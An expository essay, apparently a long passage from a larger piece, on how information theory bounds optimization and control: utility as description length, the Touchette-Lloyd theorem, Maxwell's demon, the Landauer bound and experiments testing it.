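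Samengo answers it much as Yudkowsky did, using a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. A tiny "demon" controls a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. Eventually all the gas is on the left. If there are ten molecules, each of which could have been in either chamber, the gas has lost 10 bits of entropy. Somebody who sees only the gas could say that it "wants" to shrink. That description is short and predicts the gas well as long as the demon keeps working. On this account, observers ascribe purposes to a system when doing so gives a short description that predicts well.

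Samengo adds that the result depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. The demon needs a record of where each molecule came from. If the observer counts this record as part of the system, the entropy stays constant and there is no goal to ascribe. Samengo concludes that agents are a product of observers as well as of the world. This is a much weaker claim than a one-to-one correspondence. A fall in the entropy of a chosen variable lets an observer ascribe a goal, but it does not show that anything in the system represents or prefers that goal.

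The essay also uses "entropy" for different quantities. The gas's 10 bits are a thermodynamic entropy of 10k ln 2, because the molecules' positions are part of the gas's microstate and the gas is in equilibrium before and after. The uncertainty about which parking lot contains a car is only a Shannon entropy.

### Splitting expected utility into entropy and divergence

Flint's and Samengo's accounts both leave out how much better one outcome is than another, which Wentworth's method includes by writing utilities as probabilities. The method also shows exactly how much of an agent's goal consists of reducing entropy. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) derives the method roughly as follows, for a finite number of outcomes x with utilities u(x).

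1. Turn the utilities into a target distribution, q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes. Better outcomes get higher probabilities.
2. Take logarithms. This gives u(x) = log₂ Z + log₂ q(x).
3. Let p be the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, and average both sides over it. Expected utility equals log₂ Z minus the cross-entropy, −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x).
4. The cross-entropy is the sum of two terms that are never negative: the entropy of p and the relative entropy, or divergence, of p from q.

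The result is

expected utility = log₂ Z − H(p) − D(p‖q).

The cross-entropy is the average length of a description when outcomes follow p but the code is designed for q. Such a code gives short descriptions to outcomes that q makes probable and long ones to the rest, as Morse code gives a short signal to E and a long one to Q. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore makes the world easy to describe in a code suited to its preferences. In Wentworth's example, the code has short descriptions for a finished house and long ones for piles of lumber.

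An example with three outcomes, whose utilities are 0, −1 and −10, shows how the terms trade off. Z is 1.501, its base-2 logarithm is 0.586, and q assigns the outcomes probabilities of 0.666, 0.333 and 0.0007.

| Distribution of outcomes | Entropy | Divergence from q | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst for certain | 0 bits | 10.59 bits | −10 |
| An even chance of the two best | 1 bit | 0.09 bits | −0.5 |
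| The target distribution q itself | 0.93 bits | 0 bits | −0.34 |
| The best for certain | 0 bits | 0.59 bits | 0 |

An agent that cares about its outcomes will often make them less predictable. For example, moving from the worst outcome for certain to an even chance of the two best raises the entropy by 1 bit but lowers the divergence by 10.5 bits, so expected utility rises by 9.5.

Wentworth's phrase for the second term, "make the world look like this specific model", also needs qualifying. In the table, matching the target distribution q exactly gives an expected utility of −0.34, which is worse than getting the best outcome every time. The agent aims at q only if it cannot change the entropy.

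The relative size of the entropy term depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling all the utilities (to 0, −2 and −20) leaves the preferences unchanged, but the move in the example now gains 19 units of utility. The entropy still rises by 1 bit, so the divergence now falls by 20. Because rescaling can make the share of an agent's success that counts as "entropy reduction" as small as anyone likes, no particular share is the correct one.

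A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that the narrowing can also be tiny. If a world has 2^100 possible states and someone hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest equally, satisfying that person completely reduces the uncertainty only from 100 bits to 99.58. Others asked about unbounded utilities, such as one unit for each paperclip, which make the sum Z infinite, so that q is not a proper distribution. Wentworth replied that one can leave q unnormalized and count only differences in description length, so that each extra paperclip shortens the description by a fixed amount.

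#### When the entropy is fixed

Wentworth considers the case where an agent cannot reduce the entropy, for example because of thermodynamics. In that case, only the divergence matters. A reviewer of the post stated this as a general fact, writing that the entropy "cannot be influenced in our world (due to thermodynamics)".

Whether an agent can lower the Shannon entropy of a variable x depends on what x describes. If x is the complete microstate of an isolated system, the laws of mechanics keep its Shannon entropy constant, whatever the agent does. If x is the number of paperclips or the location of a parcel, thermodynamics does not fix its entropy, and the agent can lower it to zero. The constancy in the first case follows from mechanics rather than the second law, which allows the system's total thermodynamic entropy to rise.

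*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* also gives a purely mathematical way to hold the entropy constant. Suppose an agent can let either a coin or a die decide an outcome. If we redefine the world so that both the toss and the roll always happen, and include both results in the description, the entropy is 1 + 2.58 = 3.58 bits whichever one the agent uses. The target distribution treats all the added details as equally good, so the agent's choices do not change. The method works for any decision problem of this kind.

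### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

An agent sometimes needs to know the starting state to narrow the range of outcomes. A person can get a marble to the bottom of a bowl by dropping it in with their eyes closed. But if they want a light on and can only press a button that switches it between on and off, they have to check first whether it is already on.

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proved how much looking can add. Let X be the state of a system before a controller acts, A the action and X′ the state afterward. A blind controller (engineers call it "open-loop") chooses its action independently of X. A sighted, or "closed-loop", controller lets the action depend on X. The theorem is

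H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; A).

A controller can reduce entropy by at most B + I(X; A) bits. B is the largest reduction that any blind controller can achieve from any starting distribution. I(X; A) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action, which is zero for a blind controller. Each bit of information about the starting state therefore allows at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond B.

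Suppose the light is equally likely to be on or off. Its entropy stays at 1 bit whether or not the controller presses the button, so B is 0. A controller that sees the light has 1 bit of information and can press the button only when the light is off. This reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0, which is the largest reduction the limit allows.

The proof is short and rests on one idea, that a sighted controller is a collection of blind ones.

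1. Sort all the runs by the action taken. Among the runs with a particular action a, the action is fixed, so the controller behaves like a blind one whose starting distribution is that of X given a.
2. In that group, the entropy falls by at most B, by the definition of B. So H(X′|a) ≥ H(X|a) − B.
3. Averaging over the actions gives H(X′|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
4. Knowing the action never increases the average uncertainty about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|A).
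5. Combining steps 3 and 4, H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + B. The difference H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information.

Step 1 explains why B has to cover every starting distribution, not only the actual one. *Proof Explained* (2025), a step-by-step account of the theorem, illustrates this with an environment whose state is a string of five binary digits. The controller enters a string of its own. If the two match, the new state is 00000. If they differ, the new state is one of the other 31 strings, chosen at random.

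Suppose the state is equally likely to be 00001 or 11111, so its entropy is 1 bit. A controller that sees the state always matches it and reduces the entropy by 1 bit. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time, which leaves 3.48 bits, a reduction of −2.48 bits. Adding 1 bit of information to −2.48 would give a limit of −1.48 bits, which the sighted controller exceeds. The correct B is 0, which a blind controller achieves when the starting state is already certain.

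#### Information that goes to waste

The theorem sets an upper limit, and a controller can have plenty of information and still fall short of it. Touchette and Lloyd's example is a sensor that is sometimes wrong. If the light is equally likely to be on or off and the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the sensor provides 0.53 bits, and acting on it reduces the entropy by 0.53 bits. If the light is already on nine times in ten, the same sensor provides 0.21 bits, but a controller that acts on every reading still leaves the light on nine times in ten, so the entropy does not fall.

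Position control works similarly. Suppose a cart is equally likely to be anywhere on an 8-meter track, and a sensor shows which 1-meter segment it is in. Moving the cart by the distance from the middle of that segment to the middle of the track leaves it within half a meter of the track's middle. The sensor provides 3 bits of information, and the entropy of the cart's position falls by 3 bits. If the sensor instead adds random noise with the same variance as the cart's position, and both follow a bell curve, a reading carries half a bit. Moving the cart back by the full reading replaces the uncertainty about its position with an equal amount of sensor noise. Touchette and Lloyd found that moving it back by half the reading achieves the maximum reduction of half a bit.

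### A guessing game with five bits

*Proof Explained* also uses the five-digit strings in a more forgiving game. A computer picks one of the 32 strings at random, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A player who can't see the computer's string can still narrow the range of outcomes slightly by always entering 11111. When the computer's string is also 11111, the result becomes 00000, so 00000 comes up twice in every 32 games on average and 11111 never comes up. Seeing the first digits of the computer's string makes a match more likely.

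| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Entropy left | Reduction | Ceiling from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 bits | 0.06 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 bits | 0.15 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 bits | 0.36 bits | 3 bits |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 bits | 0.89 bits | 4 bits |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 bits | 2.17 bits | 5 bits |
| 5 | 1 | 0 bits | 5 bits | 6 bits |

B is 1 bit in this game, so the ceiling is always 1 bit above the information. A blind player achieves this 1-bit reduction if the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111, because entering 11111 then always produces 00000.

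The first digits remove little entropy on their own, while the last one removes 2.83 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total reduction and not the gain from each successive digit. Information also need not reduce entropy. A player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each one never matches the string, so the output keeps its full 5 bits of entropy.

The theorem is also of interest in reverse, as a way to infer from an agent's behavior that it has information about its environment. Someone who sees a player reduce the entropy by 2.17 bits can conclude that the player's entries share at least 1.17 bits with the computer's strings, though they actually share 4. A better-chosen test gives a better estimate. If the computer uses only strings that end in 1, the same player always matches, and the entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, so the observer can infer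 at least 3 shared bits.

This inference fails when a blind action is enough to collapse the range of outcomes. For example, a pilot may have to read the wind to land safely, but a pilot who never takes off has a perfectly predictable position. B may then be as large as the whole initial entropy, in which case the theorem implies nothing about what a successful pilot knows. Like outcome entropy, the theorem concerns only the spread of outcomes, whereas a safe landing depends on where the plane ends up. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the analysis from entropy to the broad class of convex cost functions, and applies the information approach to reducing drag in a turbulent flow.

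### Where energy enters

None of the calculations so far involves a temperature or an amount of energy. The theorem holds for lights, strings and parcels alike, because the proof uses only the rules of probability. Touchette and Lloyd state that their results "do not rely on thermodynamic principles, or even physical principles".

They obtain a physical result by assuming that the controller works in a cycle on a system in contact with a heat reservoir at temperature T, and that the entropy it reduces is the system's thermodynamic entropy. By Clausius's relation between heat and entropy, each bit then corresponds to kT ln 2 of heat. One bit of information therefore lets the controller extract at most that much more heat than a blind controller could, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 K. Without the reservoir this conversion doesn't apply, so the 3 bits that the courier removes from the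 parcel's location do not correspond to an amount of heat extracted from the parcel.

Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) gives a physical result about blind control. It assumes that the system, the controller and the environment together form a closed physical system, whose dynamics preserve phase volume. Under that assumption, if a blind controller lowers the system's entropy by some amount, the entropy of the controller and the environment must rise by at least as much.

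Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a machine pushes it down without checking. The entropy of its position falls by 1 bit. Under the information theorem, the machine needs no information about the position to do this, because the push is blind and B is 1 bit. But under the physical result, entropy must rise by at least 1 bit elsewhere, for example in the motion of the molecules around the switch.

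This difference is partly hidden in the 2000 paper, because its proof of the information theorem also uses a closed system with conserved entropy. But Touchette and Lloyd created that system by adding imaginary variables, which they said need not have any physical significance, and the 2004 proof does not need them. A 2012 review of the field, *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, also presents the bound on Shannon entropy and the corresponding bound on physical entropy under repeated feedback as separate results.

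### Holding a noisy system steady

A night guard keeps the entropy of a painting's location from rising but does not reduce it. Keeping a variable in a narrow range can take a constant supply of information, even though its entropy before and after, H(X) and H(X′), is the same.

Touchette and Lloyd tested this on the logistic map, a simple formula that produces chaotic sequences. It calculates the number after x, where x is between 0 and 1, as r·x·(1 − x). With r at 3.7825, the distance between two nearby starting points grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average. The controller measures x and adjusts r slightly to keep x near 0.7356. Without these adjustments, x would stay at that value only if it were there exactly.

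Since every available action stretches the range, B is negative, about −0.59 bits per step. The controller must gain at least 0.59 bits per step just to keep the entropy constant, so it cannot confine x to an interval narrower than 1.5 times its sensor's resolution. Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 controlled sequences for each of several sensor resolutions and four target values. The intervals were always slightly wider than the theoretical minimum. When the sensor had bell-curve noise instead of a fixed resolution, the controller did noticeably worse than the minimum.

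Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, turned this into a general bound for systems that change continuously and at random. If a controller keeps such a system in a steady state, where the distribution of its states does not change, the information flowing from the system to the control actions must be at least the passive entropy rate. This is how fast the system's Shannon entropy would start to rise if the controller switched off.

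The argument divides each instant into a shift by the controller and a random change by the system itself.

1. The distribution is steady, so the shift must remove exactly as much entropy as the random change adds.
2. For anyone who knows what shift the controller made, the shift only moves the possible states along together. It does not narrow their range.
3. The narrowing therefore has to come from the dependence of the shift on the state, and the amount of that dependence is the information used.

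The bound assumes that the random changes depend only on the current state. It has no separate term for blind control, because any tendency of the range of outcomes to narrow by itself already lowers the passive entropy rate.

The simplest case is a bit that flips at random once per second on average, in either direction, and a controller whose task is to keep it at 0 as often as possible. Keeping it at 0 for 70 percent of the time takes at least 0.49 bits of information per second, and 99 percent takes at least 6.5. The controller that needs the least information sometimes deliberately flips the bit from 0 to 1. For the 70 percent target, it flips a 1 to 0 at a rate of 2.33 per second and a 0 to 1 at a rate of 0.43. A controller that only flipped 1s to 0 could act less often, but its actions would depend more closely on the state, so it would need more information for the same result.

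The best controller in this example reverses the random changes, in a statistical sense. Leighton and colleagues proved that this strategy is optimal whenever the random changes do not depend on the current state, and found it close to optimal in several other systems. Their bound also shows how much information it takes to keep a particle closer to its target than it would naturally stay. The older "data rate theorem" gives no useful answer in such cases, because it covers only the information needed to stabilize a system that would otherwise run away from its target, and a particle that already tends to return needs none.

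The opposite case is a goal that calls for a wider spread of outcomes. If the target distribution is wider than the one the system would settle into without control, the passive entropy rate can be negative. Leighton and colleagues showed in one such case that the best controller needs no information and can simply add random motion, as the courier does with the die.

The bound applies to living things too. Bacteria swim toward food while random rotation keeps turning them off course. They use around 0.01 bits of information per second to navigate, according to earlier measurements. A bacterium that knew its direction perfectly could make the best use of that information by steering continuously, but real bacteria sense only whether conditions are improving. Leighton and colleagues proved that with such limited senses and very little information, the best strategy is to reverse direction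 at a rate that depends on the heading, which some species do. *E. coli* instead tumbles into random new directions and moves up the food gradient markedly more slowly in their model.

Leighton and colleagues describe their approach as "agnostic to thermodynamic considerations". They also applied it to an information engine, for which the second law sets a limit too, so the two limits can be compared. In this engine, a laser trap holds a microscopic bead in water. Whenever the random motion of the water pushes the bead up, the controller raises the trap to keep the gain in height. The engine lifts the bead with heat from the water and does no work on average, but it has to keep measuring the bead's position.

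The second law requires the engine to use at least one bit of information for every kT ln 2 of heat it extracts. With the bead in the example, the engine can extract at most about 0.54 kT in the time the bead takes to settle in the trap. At half that rate, the second law requires 0.39 bits per settling time and the control bound requires 0.90. As the engine approaches its maximum rate, the second-law requirement rises only to 0.78 bits, while the information required for control grows without limit.

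## Where the removed entropy goes

When a machine pushes a switch down without checking its position, the entropy the switch loses must appear elsewhere, because the laws of physics never merge two microstates into one. This rule connects a variable's Shannon entropy with heat, and it applies to switches and playing cards as well as gases.

### Laws that never merge states

In a closed system, the complete state at one moment determines the state at every earlier and later moment. Two different microstates can therefore never evolve into the same one. This rule does not apply to descriptions that leave out most of the molecules. A ball can start from many positions in a valley and end up at the bottom, but the molecules in the warmed ground move differently each time.

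For continuous positions and momenta, phase volume replaces the number of states. Under Liouville's theorem, as given in MathWorld's *Liouville's Phase Space Theorem*, every region of phase space keeps the same volume even if it moves and changes shape.

The proof in *Liouville's Theorem* calculates how fast a region's volume changes. For each position q and its momentum p, the laws of mechanics are dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q, where H is the system's energy. The region stretches in the q direction at the rate ∂²H/∂q∂p and in the p direction at the rate −∂²H/∂p∂q. These rates always cancel, so the volume does not change.

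Suppose many one-kilogram pucks slide along a line without friction. At first their positions span one meter and their speeds range from 0 to 1 meter per second, with every combination of position and speed. Two seconds later the positions span three meters, but pucks at any one place differ in speed by at most half a meter per second. On a graph of momentum against position, the pucks cover the same area as before.

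Yudkowsky illustrates the consequence with a miniature refrigerator. The interior, Y, has four possible states and the exterior, X, has eight. X starts in state 1, while Y is equally likely to be in any of its four states.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| X1, Y1 | X2, Y1 |
| X1, Y2 | X4, Y1 |
| X1, Y3 | X6, Y1 |
| X1, Y4 | X8, Y1 |

The interior always ends in state 1, so its entropy falls from 2 bits to 0. The exterior ends in one of four states, so its entropy rises from 0 to 2 bits. The four starting joint states lead to four different final joint states. A law that sent all four to (X2, Y1) would cool the interior without raising the exterior's entropy, but it would merge four states into one.

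Suppose an observer remembers only that X is between 2 and 8, and not which exterior states are possible. For that observer, the exterior's entropy is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, and the total has risen by 0.8 bits. Real systems produce entropy in much the same way. *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (Norton, 2025) describes how, when a gas expands into an empty chamber, its region of phase space stretches into thin tendrils that reach every part of the chamber. The tendrils have the same volume as the original region, but the macrostate "gas throughout the chamber" also includes the space between them.

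### Heat, records and shared information

Let Y be the subsystem that an agent acts on, and let R be everything else in the closed system, including the agent. The joint Shannon entropy of their microstates is H(Y) + H(R) − I(Y; R), and it stays constant. Rearranging gives an exact balance:

fall in H(Y) = rise in H(R) + fall in I(Y; R).

Daniel C concludes that an agent can reduce a subsystem's entropy in three ways: by passing heat to the environment, keeping a record in its own memory, or using information it already shares with the subsystem. Passing heat or keeping a record raises H(R), while using shared information lowers I(Y; R).

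A refrigerator removes entropy as heat, but entropy can also leave a subsystem in other forms. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) mentions randomizing the arrangement of something in the environment. Norton gives the example of a cylinder that contains a single molecule and has a partition across the middle. Nobody knows whether the molecule is in the left or the right half. Turning the cylinder by 90 degrees puts the molecule in the top or the bottom half instead. Its horizontal position no longer depends on where it started, and the one bit of uncertainty is now in its vertical position.

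Maxwell's demon uses records. *Maxwell's Demon* (Kastner, 2025) quotes the letter in which Maxwell described a "very observant and neat-fingered being" at a hole between two vessels of gas. The being lets slow molecules through in one direction and fast ones in the other, making the hot gas hotter and the cold gas colder without doing work. Maxwell added that we can't do this ourselves, "not being clever enough".

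Under reversible dynamics, different starting states must lead to different final states. In the simpler version, where the demon collects all the molecules on one side, a molecule now on that side may have started there or come through the door. Both histories end with the same arrangement of gas, as Daniel C points out, so the demon's memory must differ between them. The memory therefore gains at least as much entropy as the gas loses.

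Many organisms and machines use records in this way and then have to clear them. Samengo describes how the enzymes that copy DNA change shape depending on where each free nucleotide came from. The enzymes must return to their working shape before adding the next nucleotide, so they pass the information on to something else. In animals, the information eventually leaves the body in the disorder of carbon dioxide, water and heat, while glucose and oxygen supply new order. Samengo concludes that anything that repeatedly pursues a goal needs a kind of metabolism, even if it is not alive.

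### A demon with two bits

Suppose a gas is equally likely to be in any of four states and a demon has a blank two-bit memory. The table shows the entropies, in bits, as the demon measures the gas, uses the result to put the gas in state 1, and then clears its memory.

| | Gas | Memory | Mutual information | Gas and memory together | Entropy passed to the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank memory | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
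| After measuring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After acting on the gas | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| After clearing the memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | at least 2 |

Measuring the gas records its state in the memory, so the gas and the memory share the same uncertainty. Acting on the measurement then removes the uncertainty from the gas but leaves it in the memory. Entropy does not have to leave for the surroundings until the last step, when the memory is erased.

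Yudkowsky's version starts from the second row, where the demon already knows the state of the gas. If the memory is in state 3, so is the gas, and the pair (M3, Y3) becomes (M3, Y1). The gas's entropy falls from 2 bits to 0 while the memory's stays at 2, so the sum of the two separate entropies falls from 4 bits to 2. This breaks no physical law, because the joint entropy is 2 bits before and after. The demon lowers the gas's entropy by using up the 2 bits of mutual information between the memory and the gas.

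The demon can do this only once with the same information. If the gas spreads out again, the demon must measure it again, which takes fresh memory. Daniel C therefore treats the free part of a demon's memory as its remaining capacity for this kind of optimization. Compressing a record frees some memory if the record has a pattern that a short program can reproduce.

### Whether measurement costs work

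For much of the twentieth century, physicists thought the demon failed because measuring dissipates energy. In 1929 Leo Szilard analyzed an engine with one molecule in a cylinder at temperature T. The engine inserts a partition, observes which side the molecule is on and lets the molecule push the partition toward the empty side. The expansion draws heat from the surroundings and yields up to kT ln 2 of work. Repeating the cycle would turn heat completely into work unless some step dissipated at least that much energy. Szilard and later Léon Brillouin attributed this dissipation to the observation.

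Bennett (1982) attributed the compensating entropy increase to erasing the record rather than to measuring. Measuring can be reversible, since copying a bit x into a blank bit y is the operation y := y + x, and y := y − x undoes it. The second operation also erases one of two identical copies with no minimum work, and this is the step in which the demon uses shared information. Copying is irreversible only if it overwrites something that the machine has no other record of. After each cycle of Szilard's engine, the memory contains "left" or "right" at random, and resetting it takes at least as much work as the engine gained, kT ln 2.

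John Earman and Norton proposed a demon meant to avoid adding entropy to its surroundings when it resets its memory. It runs one program if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right, and each program ends with its own reset. Since each program starts from a known memory state, neither reset seems to add entropy. Bennett replied that both programs then return to the same first instruction, where two possible histories merge into one, just as they do when the demon erases a bit, and that this merging adds the entropy.

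Norton and Kastner dispute Bennett's account. Norton argues that thermal motion would disrupt the measuring device. Kastner agrees with Szilard and Brillouin that measurement defeats the demon, but bases this on the Heisenberg uncertainty principle rather than on their arguments. Kastner argues that Bennett wrongly gives the demon unrestricted access to the properties of the molecules. Bennett, Norton and Kastner all hold that the demon fails, but they disagree about which step cancels its gain.

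### The Landauer bound

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a device that erases unknown information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit, a limit now called the Landauer bound. Erasing a memory means putting it in a standard state, such as 0, whatever it contained before. At 300 K the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, gives a proof that allows for thermal fluctuations. For surroundings at a single temperature, it goes as follows.

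1. At the start, the memory and its surroundings are independent of each other, and the surroundings have the Boltzmann distribution for temperature T. The Gibbs sum of the whole is then the sum of the two separate Gibbs sums.
2. Mechanics preserves the Gibbs sum of the whole. At the end, the memory and surroundings may share information, so their separate Gibbs sums add up to at least as much as the whole. If the memory's sum has fallen by some amount, that of the surroundings must have risen by at least as much.
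3. Of all distributions, the Boltzmann distribution has the lowest value of average energy minus T times the Gibbs sum. If the Gibbs sum of the surroundings rises by ΔS, their average energy must therefore rise by at least TΔS.
4. Erasing one evenly uncertain bit lowers the memory's Gibbs sum by k ln 2, so the surroundings take in at least kT ln 2.

Step 2 repeats the balance of Shannon entropies, and temperature enters only in step 3. The result gives the average heat over many runs, and a single run may release less.

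The proof holds even if the memory is not in equilibrium. A switch does not drift between up and down on its own, so by the condition for equating the two entropies, its one bit of uncertainty is not a thermodynamic entropy of the switch. Forcing it into one position still releases heat. Similarly, putting Mills's 10^20 toys on the shelf does not lower their thermodynamic entropy by 0.02 J/K, but a machine that shelved them and kept no record of where they had been would have to raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least that much.

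### Known and unknown states

Moving a system from one known state to another does not require releasing any minimum amount of heat, because it does not merge any states. If a memory certainly contains a 1, a machine can flip it to 0, and a slow enough flip can release as little heat as one likes. Similarly, a courier who takes a parcel known to be at depot 1 to depot 5 achieves 3 bits of optimization power with no minimum heat release.

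But the machine has to be suited to the known state. Bennett considers an all-purpose eraser working on a known bit. The eraser lowers the barrier between 0 and 1, which lets the bit spread over twice as much space, and then squeezes it into the 0 side. For a random bit, lowering the barrier creates no entropy, since the bit was already equally likely to be on either side, and the squeeze only moves entropy to the surroundings. For a known bit, lowering the barrier creates k ln 2 of new entropy, which the squeeze passes on as heat. Most erasure in computers is wasteful in this way. The waste can be avoided, because any deterministic computation that keeps a copy of its input can run as a series of reversible steps.

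Myrvold's version of the bound shows how the cost depends on what a machine is built for. Let δ₀ be the dissipation when an eraser starts with a 0 and δ₁ the dissipation when it starts with a 1. Dissipation here means the entropy cost that no later process can recover. The limit is

e^(−δ₀/k) + e^(−δ₁/k) ≤ 1.

An eraser can be nearly free for one starting state only if it is expensive for the other.

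| The eraser is best suited to a bit that is | Least dissipation starting from 0 | Least dissipation starting from 1 | Average for such a bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 half the time | 0.69k | 0.69k | 0.69k |
| 0 nine times in ten | 0.11k | 2.30k | 0.33k |
| 0 in 99 cases out of 100 | 0.01k | 4.61k | 0.06k |

The averages equal the Shannon entropy of the bit (1, 0.47 and 0.08 bits) times k ln 2.

### Norton's objections

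Most physicists accept Landauer's principle. One of the main objections, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), is a dilemma that Earman and Norton posed. If Maxwell's demon is subject to the second law, no principle about information is needed to show that it fails. If it is not, no such principle will stop it. Bennett conceded that the objection had some merit, but defended the principle as a way to see exactly where a demon fails and to avoid the old mistake of thinking that every measurement or copy must dissipate about kT of energy.

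Norton also objects that the bound is far below the entropy that must actually be produced at molecular scales, because no process there is sure to finish. The odds that a process is complete, rather than back where it began, are e^(ΔS/k) to one, where ΔS is the entropy it produces. If a process produces only k ln 2, the odds are two to one. Odds of 20 to one require about 3k, more than four times as much. On this view, most of the entropy produced in erasing a bit comes from suppressing thermal fluctuations, not from merging two states.

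Myrvold replies that a slow process can, on average, come as close to the limit as anyone wants. In one example, an electric field pushes a single charged molecule toward the left of its box. The field grows slowly until the molecule is as likely to be on the left as it was when the partition confined it there. Removing the partition at that moment does not change the distribution, and the field can then slowly return to zero. The heat may vary widely between runs, but the average approaches the ideal figure exponentially fast as the field's maximum strength increases.

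Much of this disagreement is about what to include in the analysis. Myrvold treats the walls and fields as controls that someone sets from outside, and leaves out the machinery that moves them. Norton analyzes the memory, the machinery and the surroundings as one system that runs by itself under a fixed law, so something has to drive the process forward. Myrvold's result is a good guide to the heat that the memory must release, but it does not refute Norton's claim about the whole apparatus.

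Norton's other objection is that not knowing where a molecule is does not add to its thermodynamic entropy. If a partition confines a molecule to an unknown half of a cylinder, adding k ln 2 for the uncertainty gives this state the same entropy as a molecule that can move through the whole cylinder. Removing the partition would then leave the entropy unchanged, although the gas expands irreversibly. Norton concludes that the extra term is a mistake, and traces it to an additive constant in Gibbs's formula that physicists usually set to zero. Setting the constant to zero is harmless for a single kind of system, but Norton argues that when a partitioned cylinder is compared with an open one, the constant for the partitioned one has to cancel the extra term.

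Norton's conclusion is consistent with the condition under which Shannon and thermodynamic entropy have the same value. The partition keeps the molecule out of half the positions that the probabilities cover, so the two entropies differ here. Norton still finds, from phase volume alone, that erasure produces at least k ln 2 of entropy if one procedure has to work for both starting states and leave the surroundings in the same macrostate. The two starting regions have equal volume and cannot overlap after they evolve, so the final macrostate must have at least twice the volume of either. Bennett describes the k ln 2 as moving from the memory to the surroundings, while Norton describes it as newly produced, but in both accounts erasing an evenly uncertain bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

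The averages in the table fall as the odds become more uneven, but Norton's minimum stays at k ln 2 because it does not depend on probabilities. Norton knows of no procedure that meets both conditions and passes less entropy to the surroundings. The closest candidate moves the partition before removing it, but this takes different equipment depending on which side the molecule is on, and passes different amounts of heat to the surroundings in the two cases. For an agent that forces a variable into a chosen state, Norton's objections all suggest that the surroundings gain at least as much entropy as Landauer's principle requires.

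### Laboratory tests

The heat from erasing one bit is so small that nobody tested the Landauer bound directly until 2012, when a group in Lyon did so with a laser-trapped particle in water. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) reports that the average heat approaches the bound as the erasure gets slower.

*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) reports a more precise experiment that included a control. A camera followed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometers wide, and a computer applied voltages that pushed the particle as if it were in a landscape with two valleys five micrometers apart. The left valley stood for 0 and the right one for 1. To erase the bit, the computer lowered the barrier between the valleys, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. The particle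 always ended up on the right.

The work needed for an erasure fell toward a limit as the cycles became longer. Extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, it was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with the theoretical value of 0.693 kT. In the control, the computer lowered and raised the barrier the same way but without the tilt. The particle was then equally likely to end up in either valley, so no states merged, and the limit was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Some individual erasures took less than 0.693 kT, and a few can return energy, because the theoretical bound applies to the average.

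Jun and colleagues calculated the work from the particle's path and the landscape, which leaves out the energy used by the camera, computer and lighting. The experiment therefore confirms the figure for the memory and the water around it, but does not test Norton's claim about the total energy required.

Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, studied how the work needed to erase a bit rises with speed. Their memory is a tiny cantilever in air that vibrates about 1,090 times a second, and its deflection up or down represents the bit. Erasures that took around a fifth of a second came within 1 percent of the Landauer bound. The simplest way to erase the bit in ten vibrations, or 9 milliseconds, takes about 1.1 kT of work.

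A very fast erasure leaves no time for heat to escape, so halving the space available to the bit doubles its temperature and takes at least kT of work on average, instead of 0.69 kT. For an erasure lasting one vibration, a neural network trained to find better schedules cut the work to a quarter of what the simple method takes.

### Two statements about switches and knowledge

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky writes that an agent that forces a switch of unknown position to 1 must dump one bit of entropy somewhere, for example by radiating a single photon of waste heat.

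This is correct if the two positions are equally likely. If the switch has a 90 percent chance of already being at 1, the minimum is 0.47 bits, and if its position is known, the minimum is zero. An agent could also look at the switch and record its position in a blank memory, which would then hold the bit instead of the photon.

A photon can carry one bit if it has at least two possible states. Suppose the machine emits a vertically polarized photon if the switch was at 0 and a horizontally polarized one if it was at 1. The photon's polarization then contains the bit that the switch lost. If the photon's polarization, direction and frequency were fixed in advance, it would carry no entropy and could not remove any from the switch. Photons of ordinary heat radiation carry about 3.6k of entropy on average, or 5.2 bits, so one of them is usually more than enough. Releasing one bit as heat into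 surroundings at 300 K takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, the energy of an infrared photon with a wavelength of 69 micrometers.

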